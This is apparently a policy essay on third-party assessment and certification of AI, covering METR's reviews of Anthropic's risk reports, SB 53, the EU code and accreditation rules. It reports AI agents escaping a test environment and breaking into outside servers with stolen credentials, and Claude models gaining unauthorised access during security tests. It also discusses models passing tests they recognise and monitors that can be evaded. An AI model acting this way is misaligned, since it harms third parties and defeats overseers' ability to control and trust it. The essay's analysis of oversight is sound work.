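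Some of the missing checks would cost little. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the model that the certifier assessed, and anyone with access to the model in service can check whether it is the same file, which would be much easier than testing an implant. But a matching fingerprint would not show whether the developer had described the training data honestly. To check that, the certifier could sample the data and compare the developer's account with the equivalent of PIP's invoices: contracts, hospital transfer records and payments to the people who labelled the images.

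The MAX case suggests different checks, because confirming that a developer has described its data honestly and supplied the right model file would not reveal a bad design. The certifier would need to see the unfavourable test results as well as the summary, and to know what had changed since each test, as the FAA needed to when Boeing gave MCAS more power at lower speeds. The certifier would also need to test the whole system with its users. MCAS was dangerous partly because Boeing had assumed that pilots would react quickly to a system most of them did not know existed.

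FAA staff observed the expanded MCAS in flight and still did not understand what it could do. A certifier with full access to an AI model could likewise miss a dangerous behaviour, so it would also need staff who know what to look for and have time to look.

If, as in the Schmitt ruling, a certifier's duty to investigate begins only when it has evidence of a problem, a certifier that never asks for the data may be safer from lawsuits than one that asks and misses something. The ruling interpreted an old directive, and a court might decide differently under the AI Act, which gives notified bodies explicit duties to check data for some systems. Where no such duty exists, as with voluntary reviews of frontier AI, the contract between developer and reviewer could specify what the reviewer must examine. A reviewer that had agreed to inspect the data could not then defend itself by saying that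 nothing in the documents had looked suspicious.

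## Frontier AI: developers' risk reports and outside reviewers

Neither US nor EU law requires a certifying organisation to approve a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, before release. Contracts therefore matter more for these models than for aircraft or medical devices. The developer usually writes the risk assessment, chooses the evidence, decides when to release the model and monitors its use. Outside reviewers work by agreement with the developer and see only what it lets them see.

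Data adequacy and model validation are also harder to define here because both depend on an intended use, such as finding bleeding in a head scan, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Developers therefore concentrate on whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A company that builds the model into a medical or hiring product still has to show that it works for that purpose.

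### What Anthropic claimed about its models

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, publishes its assessments as risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section resembles a safety case, with eight main claims and evidence for each. For instance, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

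Anthropic supports its conclusion of "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which it considers enough only for "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but they add up to much less if they all rely on tests that a misaligned model could recognise and pass. Anthropic lists this shared reliance as a limitation, along with the possibility that a model's abilities change suddenly as developers make it larger.

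### METR's review of the misalignment section

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusions, but could not check that evidence against Anthropic's own records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

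METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. It based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to align the models. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk.

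These conclusions are compatible. A model that lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims, so a reviewer can accept that the risk is low without accepting that anyone has shown the model to be aligned. But this reassurance holds only while capabilities stay limited, and developers are working to extend them.

The doubt about detection matters more than it may seem, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. A good method might give the answer "low" for 95% of low-risk models and only 5% of high-risk ones. After a "low" result, the chance of high risk would fall to:

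(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

If the method also rated 60% of high-risk models "low", the same result would leave the chance at 6.6%. The developer could honestly report both results in the same words, so readers need to know how often the method misses a high risk.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade the monitors. But the omission made the safeguards look better, and members of the public could not have discovered this on their own. METR's comment at least told them in which direction the public evidence was misleading.

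### How access and control over publication vary

METR's reviews of Anthropic's work have relied on quite different amounts of evidence, even within a few months. In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could carry out AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests of its own. METR used much more evidence in its reviews of a different part of the August risk report, on AI that automates research and development.

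| Review in 2026 | What METR received | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
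| Automated research, November | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and did |

Better access did not make the published evidence more complete. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe the important evidence it could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing. But METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts cannot propose a better one without seeing it.

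The November work also exposed a disagreement about thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, revised it after its previous risk report, and judges whether a model has reached it. Aviation applicants also propose their own criteria, but an authority has to agree to them.

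METR had been more critical of an earlier risk report, the February 2026 edition. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas a notified body that reached the same conclusion about a medical device could refuse a certificate.

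Having to give records to an outside reviewer can still lead a developer to find problems it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

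The same incidents show that outside evaluators can create risks. One evaluation partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error connected the models to the open internet even though their instructions described a simulation. Anyone who gives evaluators access to powerful models therefore also has to check the evaluators' systems.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, and that evaluators can examine this material on the public's behalf.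 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

The blogger SE Gyges rejects the comparison, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

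The criticism that METR lacks independence is less convincing than the criticism that it lacks authority. METR twice published findings that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a reviewer under the company's influence would have been unlikely to do. But METR lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor, which can demand documents and impose penalties, and which the bank cannot ask to leave.

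Outside reviewers can also depend on developers for money. METR did the Mythos 5.1 review unpaid, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, much as PIP paid TÜV. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. It also accepts accountability for the safety of its models, which it says "remains our responsibility".

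### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A reviewer also depends on the employees who answer its questions. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own inquiry.

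OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations or connect the dismissals with METR.

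The three researchers published a letter on 8 October disputing this. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives their individual accounts. Korbak reports being told, only verbally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

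Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this which account is right. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, even against safety staff, and there could have been a real policy violation without anyone at OpenAI wanting to silence criticism. But the dispute may affect METR's work either way. If staff who talk to a reviewer don't know which disclosures could get them fired, they will probably volunteer less, and the reviewer will not know what it has missed. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what auditors can see.

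A written agreement could reduce this risk by specifying what staff may tell the reviewer and letting the reviewer hear about any disciplinary case that concerns those conversations. When the Boeing delegates had a similar problem, Congress forbade their managers to interfere with their work. No equivalent rule protects contact between an AI company's staff and a voluntary reviewer.

### What California and the EU require

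California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Its full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and of any role outside evaluators played in it. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not require them to hire an outside evaluator, and it does not let the state approve or block a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about catastrophic risk.

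SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company who can deal with it. The list does not include outside reviewers, so an employee who told METR about a danger would have a weaker claim to protection under this law than one who told the attorney general.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on assessment. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk". Signatories must assess those risks and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model when they release it. They also commit to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found none. The second exception is practical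 but could excuse many developers while qualified evaluators are scarce.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Because the AI Office does not approve models in advance, the Commission can usually act on a poor risk report only after people have started using the model.

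### Proposals for audits and government approval

California has repeatedly considered compulsory audits. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits by an outside firm. A draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, offered a voluntary alternative. Its original version would have allowed private bodies designated by the attorney general to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in court against claims for injury or property damage. Supporters of such schemes now often call the private assessors *independent verification organisations*.

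*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, describes two proposals in Congress that would give the federal government stronger powers over AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would leave stronger state laws in place and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

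| Rule or proposal | Who assesses the model | Who can block it | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | The developer, which may use outside evaluators | Only the developer | The developer, for civil penalties |
| EU code with the AI Act (in force) | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | The Commission, usually after release | The developer, for fines, and for compensation where other law provides it |
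| SB 813 as introduced | A private body, if the developer seeks certification | The private body can refuse or revoke a certificate, but not stop a release | The developer, with a defence if certified |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | The regulator, before release | Transformer describes no new liability rule |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The regulator | The developer, for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

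The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act draft would help close the responsibility gap by making developers liable even for actions they did not intend. Government evaluators would also work inside these companies without depending on them for their jobs. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Requiring approval in advance, as in the MONITOR Act, would give the regulator the authority that METR lacks. It would also make safety depend heavily on the regulator's competence. The FAA, for example, certified the 737 MAX while misunderstanding MCAS. If the regulator approved a dangerous model, victims probably could not sue the regulator, for the same reason that they cannot sue the FAA over a negligent certification. The developer should therefore remain liable even after the regulator approves a model.

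### How third-party assessment can go wrong

Developers have commercial reasons to release models, and much of the evidence about the models' risks is too sensitive to publish, so the public needs a third party to examine it. But *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, warns that a poorly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

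SB 813's original defence in court illustrates the last danger. If an assessor certified a developer after a superficial review, an injured person could lose a claim they would otherwise have won. The defence would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the least demanding assessor. A legislature could limit this by withdrawing the defence whenever the developer had withheld relevant evidence. It could also make assessors share liability when their own work was careless, as French and German courts have allowed for notified bodies.

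The Center for Democracy and Technology also cites a 2021 New York City law that requires independent bias audits of AI hiring tools, but thinks its scope was too narrow to change much of what employers do. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer without a covered tool has nothing to publish. An audit duty needs a public register of who is subject to it, so that outsiders can tell whether an organisation that publishes no audit is breaking the law.

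Frontier reviews could similarly leave out everyday harms. METR's work for Anthropic concerns catastrophic risk, so a favourable conclusion does not show whether the model ranks job applicants fairly. That division of labour is sensible as long as employers do not use the review as evidence on questions outside its scope.

### Who could do the work, and whether to license them

Compulsory assessment would also require more assessors than now exist. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, but independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. The department thought the whole market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down.

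The roadmap identifies obstacles that also affect frontier reviews. Assessors need technical, legal and ethical knowledge, but no recognised qualification certifies it. Without agreed standards, customers cannot easily tell a careful assessment from a poor one. Developers are often reluctant to share information about their systems, so even a capable assessor may not see enough. The department planned for a group of experts and companies to draft a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on access. The government that published these plans left office in 2026, and its successor may not follow them.

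One response is to license AI auditors, as governments license financial auditors. A licensing body could ban auditors from owning shares in the companies they assess, and withdraw the licence of an auditor who concealed a serious problem. It could also assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from a common fund, so that developers could not choose the most lenient one.

The main objection to licensing auditors is that nobody yet agrees on what a competent frontier audit involves. METR doubts that current methods would detect a high risk, so an examination based on them could give auditors a credential without making them better at detecting such risks. The cost of a licence would also favour large firms such as Accenture over small nonprofits. Strict rules on personal ties could exclude METR, whose staff know the technology partly because they socialise with the people who build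 it. The UK roadmap considered accrediting firms but favoured working towards certification of individual professionals, starting with a voluntary code of ethics.

A first licence could avoid much of this difficulty by setting rules for auditors' conduct before their methods. Auditors would have to disclose their funding, their ties to the developer, the evidence they asked for and did not receive, and any changes the developer made to the audit report. METR already discloses much of this voluntarily. Making these disclosures compulsory would not require agreement on how to test for misalignment. However, auditors would still need a legal right to the developer's evidence, which a licence alone does not provide.

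## The accreditation rule that AI may not decide on certificates

Certification companies already use AI to read what manufacturers send them, and software could in principle also decide who gets a certificate. People who propose licensing the auditors of AI assume that those auditors will be human. In March 2026, the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, ruled out letting AI make certification decisions, in a joint bulletin for the laboratories, inspection companies and certification companies they accredit. The bulletin does not cover regulators that certify products themselves, such as the FAA, or voluntary reviewers such as METR.

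### The steps of conformity assessment

The rule applies to particular steps of conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020), the shared vocabulary of the two international bodies that write accreditation standards, defines these steps. The table below illustrates them with the scan reader, the hypothetical software that looks for bleeding in head scans.

| Step | What the certifier does | Example with the scan reader | How AI could help |
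|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chooses what to examine and gathers the material | Picks the hospitals whose scans it will sample | Propose a sample |
| Determination | Tests, inspects or audits to establish the facts | Tests the software and reads the technical file | Compare documents and flag anomalies |
| Review | Considers whether the evidence is adequate and what it shows | Asks whether the sample represents small rural hospitals | Point out gaps and contradictions |
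| Decision | Concludes whether the product meets the requirements | Accepts or rejects the manufacturer's case | Recommend an outcome |
| Attestation | Issues a statement based on the decision | Issues the certificate | Draft the certificate |
| Surveillance | Repeats some of this work to keep the certificate valid | Audits the manufacturer and checks later results | Watch for unusual results |

For products, the main accreditation standard is ISO/IEC 17065. It calls selection and determination together "evaluation", according to *Evaluation*, an entry in the glossary of the EU railway agency (ERA). For the steps after evaluation, the standard refers explicitly to people. The certifier must assign "at least one person" to review all the results, as European Accreditation's *Question 37.6 Independency of reviewer* (2019) quotes it. It must also assign "at least one person to make the certification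 decision", as European Accreditation's *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021) quotes it. Nobody who took part in the evaluation may do either job, but one person may do both, so these clauses guarantee only one independent human judgement on each certificate.

The standard dates from 2012, and its drafters probably used "person" to require that the reviewer be someone other than the evaluator. They probably did not intend to exclude machines, but the word now does so.

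### What UKAS and DAkkS allow

*The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, by UKAS and DAkkS, interprets existing standards and adds no requirements of its own. The ban on AI decisions therefore depends on the wording of those standards. Where a standard requires a competent person to make the decision, UKAS and DAkkS treat that as a "strict boundary" that applies however good the AI is technically.

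They ask certifiers to consider how an AI tool works, where in the process they use it and how heavily they rely on it. The technical design affects how much checking the tool needs. For example, a system that follows written rules is generally easier to explain than a neural network, and a system that keeps learning may need continuous validation.

The requirements for using an AI tool can depend more on where in the process a certifier uses it than on the technology. A certifier that uses AI to translate routine internal emails has few requirements to meet beyond confidentiality. If it uses the same software to translate a manufacturer's technical file, the translation becomes part of the evidence, and a mistranslated test result could change the certification decision. The certifier must therefore prevent staff from using the email translator on technical files.

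UKAS and DAkkS then sort AI use by how far the certifier relies on it:

- **Administrative support** has no effect on decisions about conformity and carries the least risk.
- **Decision support** informs a person who decides. The certifier must validate the tool, employ people competent to judge its output and guard against automation bias.
- **Attempted delegation** means letting the AI decide. Final decisions on conformity "must not be delegated to an AI system under current accreditation frameworks".

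The bulletin counts both review and decision as part of the final decision, so AI can assist the reviewer but cannot replace them. DAkkS mentions only "final decisions" in its own summary, which could wrongly suggest that an AI may carry out the review as long as a person signs afterwards.

It is harder to say where administration ends. *Quality Infrastructure Framework for the Digitalised World* (2026), from TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, describes AI agents that orchestrate "routine workflow steps", such as scheduling inspections, assigning experts and adapting test plans to new findings. Scheduling is administrative, but adapting a test plan is selection, because it changes what evidence the reviewer will see. Assigning experts could also affect the result if the agent sent the scan reader to someone who knew medical devices but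 could not judge a training set.

A certifier that adopts AI must tell its accreditation body what the tool is, where in the process it is used and how heavily the certifier relies on it. The accreditation body can then decide whether to carry out extra checks. UKAS, the British accreditation body, says it intends to add case studies to its bulletin *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* over the coming year. These would help most with borderline uses such as test planning.

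### How certifiers should control their AI tools

UKAS had already issued more detailed advice for the organisations it accredits. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025) asks them to manage an AI tool much as a laboratory manages a measuring instrument. Someone must be responsible for deciding that the tool is fit for purpose and authorising its use. The certifier should validate the tool before use, and again after any change that affects the original validation. It should also record the tool's results in a way that reveals trends.

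If the tool gives questionable results, the certifier should take it out of service until someone has corrected it and verified that it works. The certifier should also examine the effect on earlier assessments and, where necessary, notify clients and recall work.

Suppose document-checking software failed to flag test reports that referred to an old version of the product. Unlike one auditor's bad habit, this fault could affect every auditor's files. Correcting the software would fix the fault for everyone, but it would not correct the certificates already issued. The certifier would have to find every file on which staff had used the software, which it could do only if it had recorded each use at the time.

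UKAS also expects certifiers to publish how they use AI and how they validated it. Clients should be able to complain about an output they believe is wrong, and someone not previously involved should decide the complaint or approve the decision. This complaints process protects manufacturers that lose a certificate unfairly, but it is less likely to catch a certificate granted in error, because the manufacturer has little reason to complain and patients would not know about the error.

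The guidance lets the certifier decide how accurate an AI tool must be, but the certifier must show that the tool is accurate enough to produce technically valid results. A certifier that rents an AI tool must also ensure that the supplier meets the applicable requirements. That is harder with a general-purpose model, because the developer may change the model without notice and the certifier may not know that its own validation is out of date.

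### What ISO/IEC 17024:2026 adds

The first accreditation standard with explicit rules on AI is ISO/IEC 17024, which covers the certification of people, for example as welding inspectors. It would also be an obvious basis for certifying individual AI assessors, the approach that the UK government's assurance roadmap favoured.

The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2025), allows AI to supervise examinations. Section 6.5 sets conditions for using AI in any part of certification. The certifier must:

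- verify, manage and monitor the AI on an ongoing basis
- validate its outcomes with subject experts
- ensure that staff are competent to use and oversee it
- provide human oversight
- demonstrate that its use is valid, reliable and fair
- tell candidates when they are dealing with AI and obtain their acknowledgement.

A separate clause requires the certifier to show how it manages any risk that AI will bias its work. The foreword to the edition published under the same title in 2026 confirms that section 6.5 contains new requirements on AI. IAS (2026), a US accreditation body, gives the transition period as 36 months, so some certifiers may work under the old edition until 2029.

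Unlike the UKAS guidance, these are binding conditions for accreditation, but they do not clearly ban automated decisions. Under the final draft, a certifier "shall not delegate" its decisions. Anastasopoulos (2026), who works for PJLA, another US accreditation body, summarises this as "No AI-only decisions" in *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*. This is a sensible reading, especially alongside the requirement for human oversight. But "delegate" most naturally means handing a decision to another organisation, so a certifier could argue that software it owns and configures is part of how it makes its own decisions.

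Automatic marking shows why the argument has some force. If people have set the pass mark for a multiple-choice examination at 70%, a computer can compare each score with it as well as any person. Someone who then approves a list of 500 passes contributes almost nothing, because the computer has applied a decision that people made in advance. It could not do this if someone had to judge whether a candidate's unusual experience met the requirements.

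### What notified bodies say they do

At an industry conference in Lisbon in May 2026, two notified bodies for medical devices described how they use AI. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, has an internal system called IDAS, trained on data that manufacturers volunteered. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD said the system's real value was in simple tasks. IDAS checks whether a file is complete, compares passages for consistency, recognises references to standards, tracks changes and searches documents.

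GMED, another notified body, chose to build an online application portal before deciding where to add AI. Its representative, Tom Patten, said GMED was discussing how to review manufacturers' data without moving it out of their systems. That would help protect confidential records but leave the evidence under the control of the company being assessed, so GMED would need a way to detect later changes, such as a digital fingerprint of each file it had examined.

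Erik Vollebregt, the lawyer who chaired the panel, said notified bodies were under pressure to cut costs while facing backlogs and increasingly complex files. He had noticed that some auditors were starting to ask more questions, and more polished ones, and took this as a sign that they were using AI. That is weak evidence, but if auditors are using chatbots on their own initiative, their employers may not have validated the tools or notified anyone.

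TÜV SÜD is considering letting its AI communicate directly with a manufacturer's AI. Vollebregt imagined the two systems handling administrative matters, signing off on simpler issues and escalating the rest to people. This could save weeks of correspondence over missing pages, but it is hard to decide which issues are simple. If the systems signed off on a missing group of patients as unimportant, they would have settled a question about data adequacy, and the human reviewer might never learn that it had come up. The manufacturer's AI could also be refined until its answers passed the other system's checks, without any improvement in the product.

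ISO/IEC 17065 keeps evaluators out of the review so that someone else takes a fresh look at the evidence. Using the same AI model to assist with both evaluation and review would weaken that protection, even if different people were in charge of each, because the reviewer's view of the evidence would depend partly on the model that had been used to help evaluate it.

An audience member asked who would be legally responsible if a manufacturer's AI put an error into a document, the notified body missed it and the product then caused harm. Vollebregt answered that the person who decided what went into the submission was responsible. Patten pointed to the manufacturer's legal duty to ensure its documents are accurate. Both answers concern the manufacturer, but the French judgment against TÜV Rheinland in the PIP case shows that a certifier can also be liable for its own negligence. Fischer came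 closer to addressing the certifier's duty by insisting that people must base their decisions on the actual documents instead of an AI's summary.

### What accountability requires of a certifier

One argument for keeping decisions with people is that nobody can hold an AI to account. Nobody can sue it, fine it, strike it off a professional register or make it testify in court. The FAA similarly argues that AI in aircraft is not accountable for anything. A certifier could also disown a bad decision by blaming the AI or its supplier.

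The argument about lawsuits rules out an AI as the certifying organisation itself. The final draft of ISO/IEC 17024 requires a certifier to be a legal entity, or part of one, so that it can be held responsible for its work. The certifier must also have insurance, reserves or similar arrangements to cover its liabilities. But these requirements do not show that a person must make each decision. Patients with PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland, not its auditors, and they could also have sued the company if software had approved the implants.

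So the certifier can remain liable whatever tool it uses, but a claimant may still have to prove that the certifier was at fault. The certifier could respond that it validated its AI as UKAS recommends and that the tool had worked well on previous files. The patient would then have to show that the validation or supervision was careless, which could be harder than showing that an auditor ignored an invoice.

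The *Schmitt* ruling gave notified bodies a duty to investigate when they had evidence of a problem. That duty is also hard to apply when only an AI has processed the evidence. Suppose an AI processed all of PIP's invoices but failed to detect that the company was buying too little medical silicone. The evidence would have been in the certifier's files, but no employee would have known about it. It seems fair to treat a certifier as having any evidence it chose to collect and process. Otherwise, certifiers could benefit from using tools that process every document but flag few problems.

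Sanctions also work on organisations. An accreditation body can withdraw a company's accreditation, and the AI Act provides for fines on notified bodies. Personal consequences may still make someone more careful before signing, which is why Britain's law on self-driving vehicles makes a named individual answerable for safety information. Withdrawing a faulty AI can prevent more bad decisions, but the prospect of withdrawal cannot make the AI more careful beforehand. However, human assessors of AI cannot yet be threatened with losing a professional qualification, because no recognised one exists.

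A personal stake can also make decisions worse. Some of the Boeing delegates who checked the 737 MAX reported pressure from their employer. An AI has no career to protect, but the certifier controls it, and a manager who wants more approvals could change its threshold or instructions. Unlike pressure on an auditor, who can object or report it, such a change may go unnoticed unless the certifier logs every change and someone outside the company can inspect the log.

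A stronger reason to require a human decision is that an AI cannot reliably explain its own. It can write a justification, but that text may not describe what caused its output. People can also misremember or invent reasons, but a court can question them, compare their answers with their notes and punish them for lying. A patient harmed by the scan reader would want to know why the certifier had accepted this manufacturer's data. If nobody at the certifier had considered the evidence, the company could explain only why it trusted its AI.

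### When the signature is a formality

Requiring a person to decide on certificates does not ensure that they examine the evidence. A reviewer who approves whatever the AI recommends may know no more about the product than if the AI had decided alone.

Suppose a technical file has 3,000 pages and a reviewer works 40 hours a week. At two files a week, the reviewer has 20 hours for each, or 24 seconds a page. If AI prepares the files and management raises the target to ten a week, the reviewer has 4 hours for each, or less than 5 seconds a page. A good reviewer would spend longer on some pages than others, but would still need time to choose which pages to read and to follow up anything odd. At ten files a week, the reviewer would probably have to read mainly what the AI had selected.

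Existing standards already discourage such a review. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the decision to take account of all information related to the evaluation. ANAB, a US accreditation body, says a review without full information is impossible "by definition", and gives the example of relying only on an existing certificate. Relying only on an AI's summary seems no better. But a signature on each certificate would not show that this was happening. To find out, an accreditation body would have to look at reviewers' workloads and how often they disagreed with the AI.

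A formal signature can also be unfair to the reviewer who signs. If a faulty product injured someone, the reviewer's name would be on the decision even if the certifier had made a proper review impossible. The reviewer would then be a liability sink, so the certifier should assign this duty only if it gives the reviewer enough time and the authority to refuse to sign.

The signature is still worth having because it identifies someone investigators can question and gives a conscientious reviewer a chance to stop a bad certificate. But it is a weak safeguard if, in practice, the reviewer can neither answer those questions nor stop the certificate.

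### Human oversight and human accountability

TIC Council distinguishes two ideas that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to combine. *Human oversight* means that qualified people monitor a tool, check its results where necessary and can intervene. *Human accountability* means that an identified person or organisation remains responsible for the outcome, however much of the work the tool did.

A certifier can have oversight or accountability without having both. A technician who watches a dashboard and can switch off a faulty tool provides oversight, but may have no responsibility for the certificates. A company that lets software issue certificates and promises to pay for any mistakes accepts accountability, but may have nobody checking the decisions. The reply that the organisation stays liable therefore addresses accountability but not the need for oversight.

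TIC Council's definition of human accountability allows responsibility to rest with "a competent person and/or the accredited TIC organisation", so a company could satisfy it while its software made the decisions. UKAS and DAkkS go further and require a person to carry out the review and make the decision.

TIC Council wants companies to name the people responsible for choosing a model, managing its data, accepting risks and responding to incidents. This would help if an error came from choosing the wrong tool months before anyone used it on a particular file. The association recommends recording these roles in responsibility charts. The York group found such charts too coarse for AI, so certifiers might also need to trace how one person's mistake could affect the next person's work.

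The association also asks regulators to require independent tests of decision-support tools on reference datasets, with comparisons between organisations. These tests could show whether a certifier's own validation was adequate. Without them, the certifier would be judging a tool it had paid for and wanted to use.

### Whether the rule rests on principle

UKAS and DAkkS limit their ban to "current accreditation frameworks". TIC Council considers fully automated conformity decisions unacceptable "in the current state of innovation", but wants rules that leave room for them later. Its members have commercial interests on both sides, since they sell human expertise and could cut costs by using less of it. Vollebregt told the Lisbon panel that the law governing notified bodies is based on qualifying people, not AI models. All three describe rules that legislators or standards committees could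 change.

The 2025 draft of another standard, ISO/IEC 17067 on certification schemes, covers assessment activities that automated tools perform without people. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (Anastasopoulos, 2026), the draft treats those who design, deploy or operate such tools as indirectly performing the assessment. This does not authorise an AI to make the final decision under ISO/IEC 17065, but it shows that the committee behind these standards considers automated assessment possible.

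The draft's approach ensures that someone is responsible, but could divide responsibility among too many parties. If a certifier, a software company and a model developer were all indirectly performing the assessment, each could blame the others when a certificate proved wrong. TIC Council avoids this by keeping the certifier responsible for the decision and using contracts to settle what the technology suppliers owe the certifier. This is better for an injured patient, who can identify the company on the certificate but probably not the developer of its software.

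One part of the rule does rest on principle. People rely on what a certificate states, so somebody must be answerable to them if the statement was careless or false. An AI that could not own property, owe duties or bear a penalty could not be answerable in this way, however accurate it became. Changing this would require giving AI systems legal standing of their own.

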